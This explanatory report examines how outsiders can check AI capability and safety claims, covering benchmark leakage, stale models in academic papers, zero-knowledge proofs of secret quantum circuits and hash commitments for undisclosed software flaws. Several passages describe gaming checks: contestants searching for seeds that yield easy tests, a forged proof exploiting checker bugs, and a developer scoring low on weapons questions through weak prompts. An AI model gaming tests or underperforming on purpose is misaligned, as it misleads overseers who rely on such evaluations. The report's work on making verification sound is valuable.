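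According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster's suspicions rest on the method and on his use of Codex. He knew of almost nobody else working with smooth forces. He had also been putting his drafts into Codex, and says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them. He said he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and was not accusing anyone, but he wants an independent investigation. He also alleges that Bubeck pressed to have Alpöge removed as an author.

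OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. It says that it tried every official version of the problem, with and without an outside force, and that the proofs differ significantly. Its Euler result has no outside force, unlike the pair's, and OpenAI acknowledges that they solved the forced version first. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". At first the company said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that a day later OpenAI told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system.

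The later statement covers the weeks around the August breakthrough but not the drafts from earlier in the year. It also depends on training records that only OpenAI can inspect. No public evidence shows that the company used the pair's work, but the Lean code cannot rule that out. An auditor with the dated prompts and a list of the training data could probably determine whether it did.

OpenAI says a rumour was enough to start the project. This is an example of what Bostrom called an idea hazard, though the result here was a scientific race rather than a weapon. Tao warned that researchers may now stop sharing promising ideas, because even a rumour of progress can prompt a huge AI effort on the same problem. In *A Modest Proposal*, a blog post written the day after the announcement, Peter Woit of Columbia University suggested that mathematicians adopt the standards of experimental science.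 Anyone who publishes an AI proof would have to describe the agents, training data, prompts and dates. That would help settle disputes over credit and let other researchers use the same methods.

### Test scores and real work

A proof shows that a model solved one problem in a subject where a computer can immediately check the model's answers. Most work can't be checked this way, so developers also publish scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme.

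FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs, is one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks. When its top level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between strong models. A developer that reports 98% on Tier 4 next year will therefore tell readers little about whether its model is better.

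Epoch AI also tested how well scores predict ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own research and marked the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. The tasks came from one employer, so the results don't establish which model is better at work in general, but they do show that models with similar index scores can differ enough for a customer to notice.

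A developer can also raise a score without improving the model, most simply by choosing which tests to report. It is harder for readers to detect leaked questions, which the model may have memorized if they and their answers were in its training data. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 index of company transparency that found no major developer adequately reporting how far its tests and training data overlap. Researchers can leak questions too. An earlier review of 255 studies estimated that those studies had exposed about 4.7 million test items to the models in a single year.

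In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mediafax reports that GPT-5.5 Pro, a publicly available model, later reproduced the result by itself in eight attempts. Such a replication is some of the best evidence outsiders can get, provided that the second model had not seen the published proof.

Test settings also matter, since a model usually does better with more time to reason, software tools and a program that lets it work in many steps. The "Frontier Lag" audit described below illustrates this with a test in which nine settings each reduce a model's performance by 5%. The test would show only 63% of what the model can do, or 39% if each setting reduced performance by 10%. Real settings interact, so the losses would not multiply so neatly.

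The number of attempts can change a score just as much. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. Counting the best of ten is reasonable for proofs that Lean can check, but misleading for medical advice, because the patient cannot tell which of the ten answers is right.

### How academic papers understate AI

Companies have reasons to show their models at their best, but academic studies tend to understate what models can do. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched a database of scholarly work for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026. Of the 112,303 papers that matched its keywords, 18,574 tested language models. The study rated the tested models on Epoch AI's index, where GPT-5 scores 150, and compared each with the best publicly available model at the time of the test.

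This gap was measurable for 12,668 papers, with a median of 10.45 points, and it was growing by about four points a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. A doctor might read that AI fails at diagnosis when the study had tested only a cheap, outdated model with its reasoning switched off. Only about a fifth of the full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on.

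The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the full papers gave the date of the test, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a rated model, the median gap was just 3.52 points. This may be because careful researchers both record dates and use better models, or because the estimated dates are too late. The audit also relies on an index that can miss real differences, as Epoch AI's own comparison shows. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, so they do not know how many conclusions would not hold for a newer model. They accuse nobody of bad faith and suggest that slow publication and limited access to the best models may explain the gap.

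Their remedy is a 13-item reporting checklist that they want journals to enforce and funders to require. They also want funders to pay for access to current models.

### A proposal for safety claims

Companies often publish less evidence for claims that a powerful model is safe than for ordinary test scores. Yet a mistaken safety claim could do far more harm than an outdated test, which may lead a doctor to ignore a useful tool. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this mismatch an "evidential inversion" and want NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, to correct it in the papers it accepts.

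Their proposal covers papers that argue a highly capable model is safe enough, falls below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. A test score alone would count only if the paper used it to support such a conclusion. Authors would have to list every safety claim, its scope and the material needed to check it. For example, if outside testers found that a model gave no significant help with biological weapons, readers would need to know the test method, what level of help the testers counted as significant, and why.

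By default, authors would publish enough for others to rerun the test. If that would be dangerous, they would show the material in confidence to a panel or approved auditors and publish a summary. The paper could then make a strong but qualified claim. Authors who could not show the material even in confidence would have to explain why. They could still describe their experience, but could not use it to argue that the model is below a threshold or ready for release.

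The last rule is the most useful part of the proposal, because it lets a developer keep a secret but not use the secret as proof of safety. Its main weakness is that companies publish most of their safety claims in system cards and on their own websites, where a conference has no say. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that system cards cite research from NeurIPS and that other conferences have copied its rules before. A company could still avoid the requirement by not submitting a paper. Panels would also need members who can judge dangerous material and whom both sides trust to keep it secret.

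### A checklist for capability papers

A reader can check a capability claim properly only if the paper states:

1. **The exact claim.** For a machine-checked proof, this includes the formal statement, its definitions, any missing steps or added assumptions, and any differences from the written paper.
2. **The model and the date.** The paper should give the version tested, the day of the test, and whether outsiders can use the same model.
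3. **The settings.** These include the prompts, reasoning mode, tools, internet access, time limit and number of agents.
4. **The human help.** Readers need to know who chose the problem, gave hints, passed on ideas, picked the answers and edited the text.
5. **The attempts.** The paper should say how many problems the model tried, how many tries it had at each, how many failed, and how the authors decided which results to report.
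6. **The cost.** A figure should come with a statement of whether it includes failed attempts, checking and staff time.
7. **The sources.** Authors should cite the work that the result builds on and say what the model could look up. They should also say whether its training data might have included the test questions, the answers or other people's unpublished drafts.
8. **The marking.** For anything a computer cannot check, readers need the marking scheme and the identity or qualifications of the markers.
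9. **The scope.** A claim about "AI", or about work unlike the test, needs evidence of its own.
10. **The omissions.** The paper should say what the authors withheld, why, and who outside the company has seen it.

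## Proving a result exists without revealing it

A developer can sometimes use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a result without disclosing it. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing why.

Suppose Peggy has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and Victor, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. Peggy wants to convince him without telling him which is red. Victor takes one ball in each hand, puts both behind his back, secretly decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. Peggy then says whether he swapped them. If the balls differ, she is right every time. If they were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

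Peggy is the prover and Victor is the verifier. Their procedure is complete because an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, and sound because a prover whose statement is false will almost certainly fail. It is also zero-knowledge because Victor learns that the balls differ but not which one is red.

Victor has to take part in person. To make a proof that anyone can check later, cryptographers replace his random choices with digits from a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of random-looking digits. Software called a zero-knowledge virtual machine applies these methods to whole programs. The security firm Trail of Bits gives an example in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. A user secretly enters 2 and 3 into a program that adds two numbers, then publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Readers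 can check the proof but cannot tell whether the user entered 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

### Google's secret quantum circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the traffic on the web. Each user has a private key and a public key derived from it, and no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover the private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could recover it with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has built one yet, so researchers estimate how large it would have to be.

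In March 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by Google Quantum AI, lowered those estimates. A quantum circuit is a list of operations on qubits, which serve as a quantum computer's memory. The slowest common operation is the Toffoli gate, so the number of these gates largely determines how long an attack takes. The team reported one circuit that needs at most 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another that needs 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. They estimated that either circuit could run on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than in earlier estimates. If the machine did half the work in advance, it could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment,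 so a thief could sometimes intercept a payment before it is recorded.

The Google team had published its circuits for attacking RSA, but it withheld its circuits for attacking the cryptography that protects cryptocurrencies. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, explained that they did not want to show attackers how to carry out the attack. They also did not want to publish estimates without evidence, because cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence and an unsupported warning could itself do damage. But Babbush and colleagues feared that if they kept quiet, people who overestimated the difficulty of an attack would put off replacing the vulnerable cryptography. Google consulted the US government, published a zero-knowledge proof that the circuits exist, and urged other teams to do the same.

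Google's proof covers one step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve, which accounts for most of the computation.

1. The team wrote a program that simulates and tests a circuit. It published the program and kept the circuit secret. The circuit uses only operations that an ordinary computer can simulate one input at a time.
2. The program computes a fingerprint of the circuit, which ties the proof to that particular circuit.
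3. It feeds the circuit's own bytes into a hash function, SHAKE256, to generate 9,024 pseudo-random inputs.
4. It runs the circuit on every input and stops with an error if any answer is wrong.
5. It counts the qubits, the total operations and the average number of Toffoli gates, and checks them against published limits.
6. SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, records the state of its simulated processor at every step of the program. It divides this record of several billion steps into pieces of about four million instructions, proves that each piece follows the processor's rules, and merges the proofs into one.
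7. The merged proof might still leak information, so SP1 converts it into a type called Groth16, which is short and has zero knowledge.

For the first circuit the limits were 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and for the second they were 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. Both circuits had to stay within 17 million operations. The whole attack takes 28 additions, each of which needs another 196,608 gates to look up a stored point. For the first circuit, that makes

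(2,700,000 + 196,608) × 28 ≈ 81 million gates

which is within the published estimate of 90 million. Groth16 itself relies on elliptic curves, so a future quantum computer could forge such a proof. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge the irony.

Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, an essay by a cryptography consultancy, points out how much the proof leaves to trust. The proof does not cover the rest of Shor's algorithm or the assumption that engineers can keep error rates low across 500,000 qubits. Readers can confirm only the one statement Google chose to prove, and cannot study the circuit to find mistakes or improvements. Even without showing the circuits, Google persuaded this sceptical firm to act. The firm advised its clients to design new systems with post-quantum cryptography, because preparing too early wastes some money while preparing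 too late could expose their keys.

### What 9,024 tests can establish

The proof does not show that the circuit is always right, and it doesn't need to. According to Babbush and colleagues, an error in 1% of the values makes Shor's algorithm fail at most 1% of the time. They therefore set out to show that the circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs. If a circuit is wrong on a fraction e of inputs, its chance of passing 9,024 independent random tests is

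(1 − e)^9024

| Share of inputs the circuit gets wrong | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 8,300 |
| 0.01% | about 41% |

Nobody could get a circuit with a 1% error rate through these tests by luck, but a prover could get one with a 0.1% error rate through by trying repeatedly. The test inputs depend on the circuit's bytes, so adding two operations that cancel each other out produces a new set of tests without changing what the circuit does. The prover can expect about one in 8,300 such variants to pass, and can then publish a proof for that one alone.

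People have searched for easy tests in practice. After Google's announcement, organisers including one of the paper's co-authors set up ECDSA.Fail, a public contest to design cheaper circuits, which used the same testing method. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how contestants added a 48-bit number to a circuit, encoded as operations with no effect, then searched for a number that produced easy tests. This search was the main change in 19 of the 400 accepted versions the researchers classified, and about half of the versions they audited combined it with a real improvement.

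They later adapted the leading July circuit for a full attack. The adapted version failed on about 0.19% of 100,000 random inputs, and they could not detect a difference between its error rate and the original's. A circuit with that error rate would pass 9,024 random tests about once in 31 million tries. The original had passed all the contest's tests, so its designers had almost certainly searched for a favourable set of tests.

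Even a prover who searched for easy tests by trying all 281 trillion 48-bit numbers could expect to hide an error rate of only about 0.4%. A quantum attack can tolerate such errors, and nothing suggests that Google did this search. But an error rate that small would matter a great deal for a claim that a system almost never fails, such as a claim about an AI model's safeguards.

The remedy is to choose the tests after the prover can no longer change the circuit. In a follow-up paper, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) fixed their circuits before generating 100,000 new inputs. One repaired circuit passed them all, which makes an error rate above about 0.003% unlikely. The researchers could still construct inputs that broke the circuit's assumptions. Random tests measure how often a circuit fails, but they usually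 miss failures that an adversary could trigger deliberately.

### A better proof that was false

About two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published its own proof, which seemed to beat both of Google's circuits. The firm reported 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates, and Google's checking software accepted the proof. Trail of Bits had found bugs in the program that tests the circuits, rather than making a discovery in quantum computing.

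One bug affected the gate count. The program identifies each type of operation by a number from 0 to 17, but it did not check that the numbers in a circuit file fell in this range. Certain larger numbers made it carry out a Toffoli gate without adding it to the total. The forged circuit used almost six million Toffoli gates. A total of zero would have made an expert suspicious, but a forger could have used the same bug to claim any believable figure.

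The second bug let a gate use the same qubit as both input and output, which reset the qubit to zero. Gates in a quantum computer have to be reversible, so they cannot erase information like this. The forged circuit could therefore run in Google's simulator but not on a real quantum computer.

Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claim was unaffected because its own circuits did not rely on the bugs. But for those two weeks, a reader could not have told a real advance from a forgery by checking the proof. SP1 had correctly proved that the program ran and reported success, but the program could report success when it should not have. A Lean proof has a similar weakness if its author states the wrong theorem, but a specialist can usually read a theorem much faster than a simulator, its libraries and the compiled code.

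The problem probably arose in part because every extra check makes a zero-knowledge proof slower to produce. Trail of Bits presumes that Google left some checks out for that reason. The firm found the bugs because Google published its simulator with good instructions. A developer planning a similar proof should release the checking program and pay outsiders to attack it before anyone relies on the result.

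### How long the secret lasted

On 1 June 2026, two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, along with the code to build the circuits. His circuits use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates.

The main idea came from a paper that members of the Google team had published on another quantum algorithm a few months before their announcement. The part of adding two points that takes the most resources is a division. Earlier circuits did this with an extended form of Euclid's method for finding common divisors, which takes a lot of memory because it updates two pairs of numbers together. Schrottenloher's circuit works through the first pair alone and records the choice made at each step, then applies the same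 choices to the second pair, so the two pairs never have to be in memory at full size at the same time.

Contestants at ECDSA.Fail adopted the same idea and developed it further. More than 100 people took part, and they did most of the work with AI agents. The contest scored each circuit by multiplying its number of qubits by its number of Toffoli gates, and by 26 July the best score was less than half that of Google's second circuit. The contest's task was slightly easier than Google's, so the fairest comparison uses the version that Long and colleagues adapted for a full attack.

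| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Could outsiders inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No |
| Trail of Bits, forged | 1,164 | 0 reported, 6.0 million used | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |
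| Long and colleagues, adapted contest circuit | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Yes |

Symbolic Software had asked in April for an independent reproduction of the estimates, and Schrottenloher's work provided one. It is better evidence for the estimates than the zero-knowledge proof because anyone can examine the design as well as test it.

### Gidney's case for open publication

Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the original improvement, had planned to publish the circuits as usual, but others objected that this might help attackers more than defenders. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), a blog post written on the day Schrottenloher's paper appeared, Gidney said the team had not expected the secret to last the year. They knew that anyone who read their earlier papers carefully could work it out.

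Gidney gives three reasons to expect such secrets to fail even without that kind of clue. The first is that announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks a company that announces a solution and refuses to share it could easily multiply the number of people working on the problem by a hundred. He cites ECDSA.Fail as a direct consequence of the paper. But the contest also benefited from Schrottenloher's open publication, so its later progress can't be attributed to Google's announcement alone.

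His second reason is that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics as a student because he thought they were homework. A zero-knowledge proof makes this hazard worse than a rumour would, because rivals can be confident that they are not wasting their time. Google's proof also gave rivals exact targets for the number of qubits and gates.

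The third is pressure on the person who holds the secret. A proof hides the method but reveals who has it, so a criminal or a government could threaten that person. Gidney thinks it would be foolish to publish such a proof if powerful quantum computers already existed.

He concludes that "we should just publish openly." For these circuits, the evidence supports him. Nobody had a machine that could run them, so two months of secrecy protected no one. An open paper would have given defenders the same estimates and spared them a forged proof.

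Gidney's objections are weaker for an attack that works on ordinary computers, since criminals could use it as soon as they learned it. If defenders can install a fix in a month, keeping the attack secret for two months is enough. The developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to persuade them to hurry, then publish the details afterwards. Trail of Bits likewise argues that these proofs can show why a patch is urgent but cannot replace eventual disclosure, because defenders learn from the details. When a fix takes years, as replacing a form of cryptography does, Gidney's objections regain much of their force.

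### Which AI claims can be proved this way

Zero-knowledge proofs suit claims about a specified computation on a fixed input, but many of the claims AI companies most want people to believe are not of this kind.

| Claim | Can a zero-knowledge proof support it? |
|---|---|
| This model gave this reply to this prompt | Yes |
| This model scored 80% on these questions | Yes, if a program can mark the answers |
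| We have a machine-checked proof of this theorem | Yes in principle, by proving that the proof checker accepted it |
| We have a program that breaks this cipher | Yes, if the program is short enough to run inside the proof system |
| Our model is the best at finding software flaws | No, because no fixed set of tests settles it |
| Our model found this result without human help | No, because the result would be the same if a person had found it |
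| Our model never saw the test questions in training | Not at a practical cost, because the proof would have to cover the whole training run |

A company that has found an attack on cryptography may be able to prove it without a zero-knowledge proof. If the company can factor very large numbers, it can ask outsiders to generate one for the test and then publish the factors. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, and they reveal almost nothing about the method. OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer this kind of evidence in their joint statement on cryptography in December. They may have had good reason, because attackers would still learn from such a demonstration which kind of cryptography had failed.

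A zero-knowledge proof about a secret circuit or program, like a published mathematical proof, does not show who or what produced the result. A developer that wants credit for its model has to prove something about the model's own computation, and that proof takes much more computing power to produce.

### What it costs to prove a model's answers

In November 2026 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and several partners released FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model generated a particular reply. An outside tester could use it to confirm that a company sells the same model that the tester examined. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports the results for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. The developer first spends about 39 minutes committing to the model, which fixes it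 without revealing it. One H100, a common AI chip, can then prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to verify. Proving uses about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

At those rates, one chip would take about 2.6 hours to prove a benchmark of 1,000 questions with 1,024 tokens each, and a verifier would take 4.7 hours to check the proof. Many developers could afford that. But OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, which would take one chip about 37 years to prove, or 1,000 chips about two weeks, even if OpenAI's model needed no more computation per token than Maverick. Such a proof would show that the model wrote the text, and if OpenAI also published the prompts, readers could see what help they gave the model. The proof could not rule out that someone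 had trained the model on the key idea beforehand.

FlashProve's designers tried to avoid the kind of bug that Trail of Bits exploited. They wrote one version of the checking program in Lean and proved that it accepts only valid statements. Their faster version gave the same results on every test. They do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

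*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes another design, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare for the test. The auditor chooses how to score the model, and the developer commits to the model's parameters before the auditor chooses the test texts. The developer then runs the model on those texts and proves the score without revealing the parameters. Because the auditor can write new questions after the developer commits, it matters much less whether the training data contained old ones.

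A proof for 512 tokens would take an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it would take less than half a second. These estimates add up separately measured operations on artificial data, so a complete run might be slower. The method also uses a simplified copy of the model with whole-number parameters. Its standard score measures how well the model predicts a given text, which is easier to prove than how well the model carries out a long task. The largest model considered is small by current standards.

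Proving how a developer trained a model takes far more computation. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with ten million parameters. Training a large language model takes a great many steps, each on a model thousands of times larger.

A proven score can still mislead if the developer picks which results to publish. When making safety claims, a developer may want its model to score badly on questions about biological weapons. It could get a low score from a capable model by using a poor prompt or too little reasoning time, and the proof would still be valid. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificates support only the stated score on the chosen texts and do not guarantee that a model is safe. An auditor who wants to know what a model can do therefore has to control the prompts, tools and time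 limits as well as the questions.

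## Committing to findings now and revealing them later

A developer whose finding does not suit a zero-knowledge proof can publish a hash commitment instead. The developer runs the secret document through a hash function, publishes the resulting short string, and releases the document when it is safe to do so. Anyone can then hash the document and compare the two strings. If they match, the developer must have had exactly that document when it published the hash.

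Scientists used a cruder version of this method in the seventeenth century. In 1610 Galileo sent colleagues a jumble of 37 letters, which he later rearranged into a Latin sentence announcing that Saturn looked like three bodies. He wanted to prove that he had seen this first without revealing it to rivals. But the anagram did not tie him to a single claim. Johannes Kepler tried to solve it and found a different Latin sentence, about two companions of Mars, that used exactly the same letters.

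### Binding and hiding

A good commitment is binding, meaning the developer cannot later pass off a different document as the original, and hiding, meaning nobody can work out the document from the hash.

To break the binding, a developer would have to prepare two documents with the same hash. If the hash is 224 binary digits long, finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2¹¹² attempts, or 5 followed by 33 zeros, far more than any computer could make.

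Hiding is easier to get wrong. Nobody can run a good hash function backwards, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. If a company published the hash of "We can break RSA", a rival who suspected as much could confirm it in seconds. The remedy is to add a long string of random text, r, before hashing:

commitment = H(r, message)

The developer keeps r secret until it opens the commitment, then publishes r with the message. If r has 256 random binary digits, a rival who guesses the message correctly still has about 10⁷⁷ possible values of r to try. A long report full of code may be unpredictable enough without r, but a short message rarely is, and adding r takes almost no effort.

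### A paper title guessed overnight

In November 2026, Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, posted a hash of the title of an unpublished Anthropic paper so that he could later prove he had known about the result, but he left out the random text. According to *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), he was one of many cryptographers briefed on the result. Michael DeBono, a security researcher, used Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz dates the hash to Sunday 29 November and the correct guess to 7:10 the next morning. The two posts' identification numbers, which encode the time of posting, put them about 10 hours and 25 minutes apart.

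The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026) reports that its journalists confirmed DeBono's match by hashing the title themselves and getting the same string. The Block attributes the original hash to Nadim Kobeissi, another cryptographer who had seen the research, but Aaronson links to Hoskinson's post and Mowshowitz also names Hoskinson. This disagreement does not affect the lesson about guessable messages.

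The title has 16 words. A computer testing a million titles a second would need about 300 years to try every combination if there were ten candidates for each word, but only 43 seconds if there were three. A language model trained on thousands of cryptography papers is good at narrowing down the candidates, so messages that were once safe to hash without random text may no longer be safe.

The title also revealed the main result. It begins "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices". Problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) underlie the leading methods of post-quantum cryptography, so specialists could tell at once that Anthropic had found a faster quantum attack on some of these problems. The leak did little harm, because Anthropic released the papers that evening and the attack is far too slow to threaten keys of the size people use. If the attack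 had been practical, attackers would have learned from the hash where to look before most defenders had heard of it.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic used hash commitments more carefully in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. They put a program and its source code in a sealed environment and asked the model to find a security flaw. Separate agents examined different files, starting with those most likely to contain flaws, and a final agent discarded mistaken or trivial reports.

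Carlini and colleagues could describe a few repaired flaws in full. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but they noted that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. The whole search took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings.

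They also tested the model on flaws that were already public, which let them show its skill at writing attacks without endangering anyone. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that a real attacker would also have to get past to take over a computer.

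Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes for flaws that nobody had fixed yet. Each was the hash of a report or a working attack, on targets such as browsers, a phone's lock screen and cryptography libraries. They acknowledged that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents and that the files "could be empty". Even if all 15 were genuine, they would be a tiny, hand-picked sample of the thousands of flaws that Anthropic claimed. The larger number was based mainly on the model's own ratings. Human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they checked, and Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from that result.

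Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw. The deadline for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement was 20 August. On 17 July the post still showed all 15 hashes and none of the documents, so readers could not yet use the hashes to check anything, although one of the flaws had become public on the morning of the announcement. The post did not list when Anthropic had reported each flaw, so readers could not tell whether any document was overdue. Once Anthropic releases a document, a reader can check it by computing its SHA-3 hash and comparing that with the hash in a copy of the April post, preferably one that Anthropic does not control.

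Few outsiders could test the model. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so that they could repair important software before attackers had comparable models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. The partners could check Anthropic's claims about the model for themselves, but they were also the company's customers and collaborators.

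### From candidate to published flaw

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of hashes for the flaws that its models find in open-source software, and anyone can copy the ledger. The procedure, which Anthropic (2026) describes on its disclosure dashboard, works roughly as follows.

1. Claude models search the code and add each suspected flaw to a list of candidates.
2. Anthropic sends candidates to one of six outside security firms, giving priority to the most serious. The firm tries to reproduce the flaw, judges whether it is real and how severe it is, and writes a report for the maintainers.
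3. Anthropic sends other candidates straight to the maintainers without this check, in some cases because they have asked for them.
4. Before the maintainers hear of a flaw, the ledger shows only a hash of its details and a date. After Anthropic reports it, the ledger also shows its status, its severity ratings and the date of discovery.
5. The maintainers decide whether to fix the flaw and whether to publish an advisory about it.
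6. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw and publishes the details, which readers can check against the hash. The period is normally 90 days, or about 45 days from the release of a fix if that comes sooner.

On 2 November 2026 the dashboard listed 37,966 candidates. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of these reports and fixed at least 629 of the flaws.

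| Ratio | Result | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed to candidates | 6,376 of 37,966, or 16.8% | How much of the list outside firms have checked | Whether the other 31,590 candidates are real |
| Confirmed to reviewed | 6,009 of 6,376, or 94.2% | The firms found few false alarms | Whether the flaws are new, serious or worth fixing |
| Reported after review to confirmed | 1,862 of 6,009, or 31.0% | Reporting is slower than confirmation | How many of the rest are waiting, and how many are duplicates |
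| Acknowledged to reported | 3,635 of 5,087, or 71.5% | Most reports got a reply | Whether the maintainers agreed with them |
| Known to be fixed to reported | 629 of 5,087, or 12.4% | A minimum for the share that maintainers fixed | Whether the rest are false, unimportant or waiting |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports, nearly two-thirds, straight to maintainers without an outside check, up from 1,129 in May. These unchecked reports may include false alarms that no firm had a chance to remove, so dividing 5,087 by the 6,009 confirmed flaws does not show that Anthropic reported 85% of them.

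The 94.2% figure is the most impressive, but it does not apply to the whole list. Anthropic chose which candidates to review first, and the least promising ones may not have been reviewed yet. The figure also counts flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms work for Anthropic, although approving reports that maintainers then rejected would damage their reputations.

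Some flaws are real but less serious than Claude rates them. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be both real and high or critical. Agreement was higher on the November dashboard, where Claude and the outside firms gave the same severity rating to 88.0% of 1,868 findings. But those findings come from the ledger, which lists only flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so it probably leaves out many that the firms had downgraded. Even in this group, the firms agreed with only 170 (56%) of Claude's 302 critical ratings. Estimates of the number of critical flaws are therefore likely to be too high if they rely on Claude's own ratings.

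The number of fixes is harder to inflate, because maintainers have to agree that a flaw matters and then do the work. It also rises slowly and omits some fixes that maintainers release without an advisory. Some maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were overwhelmed and asked it to report flaws more slowly. A low share of fixed flaws is therefore weak evidence that the reports are wrong, and better evidence that the model finds flaws faster than people can repair them, which is a problem for defenders even if every report is right.

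### What a developer can still get away with

A developer can exploit hash commitments by opening only the ones that make it look good. Suppose it publishes hashes of 1,000 guesses about where flaws might be, and 50 turn out to be right. If it opens only those 50, each guess will match its hash and readers will think the developer is always right. A stock tipster can do the same by committing to both "up" and "down" and opening whichever comes true.

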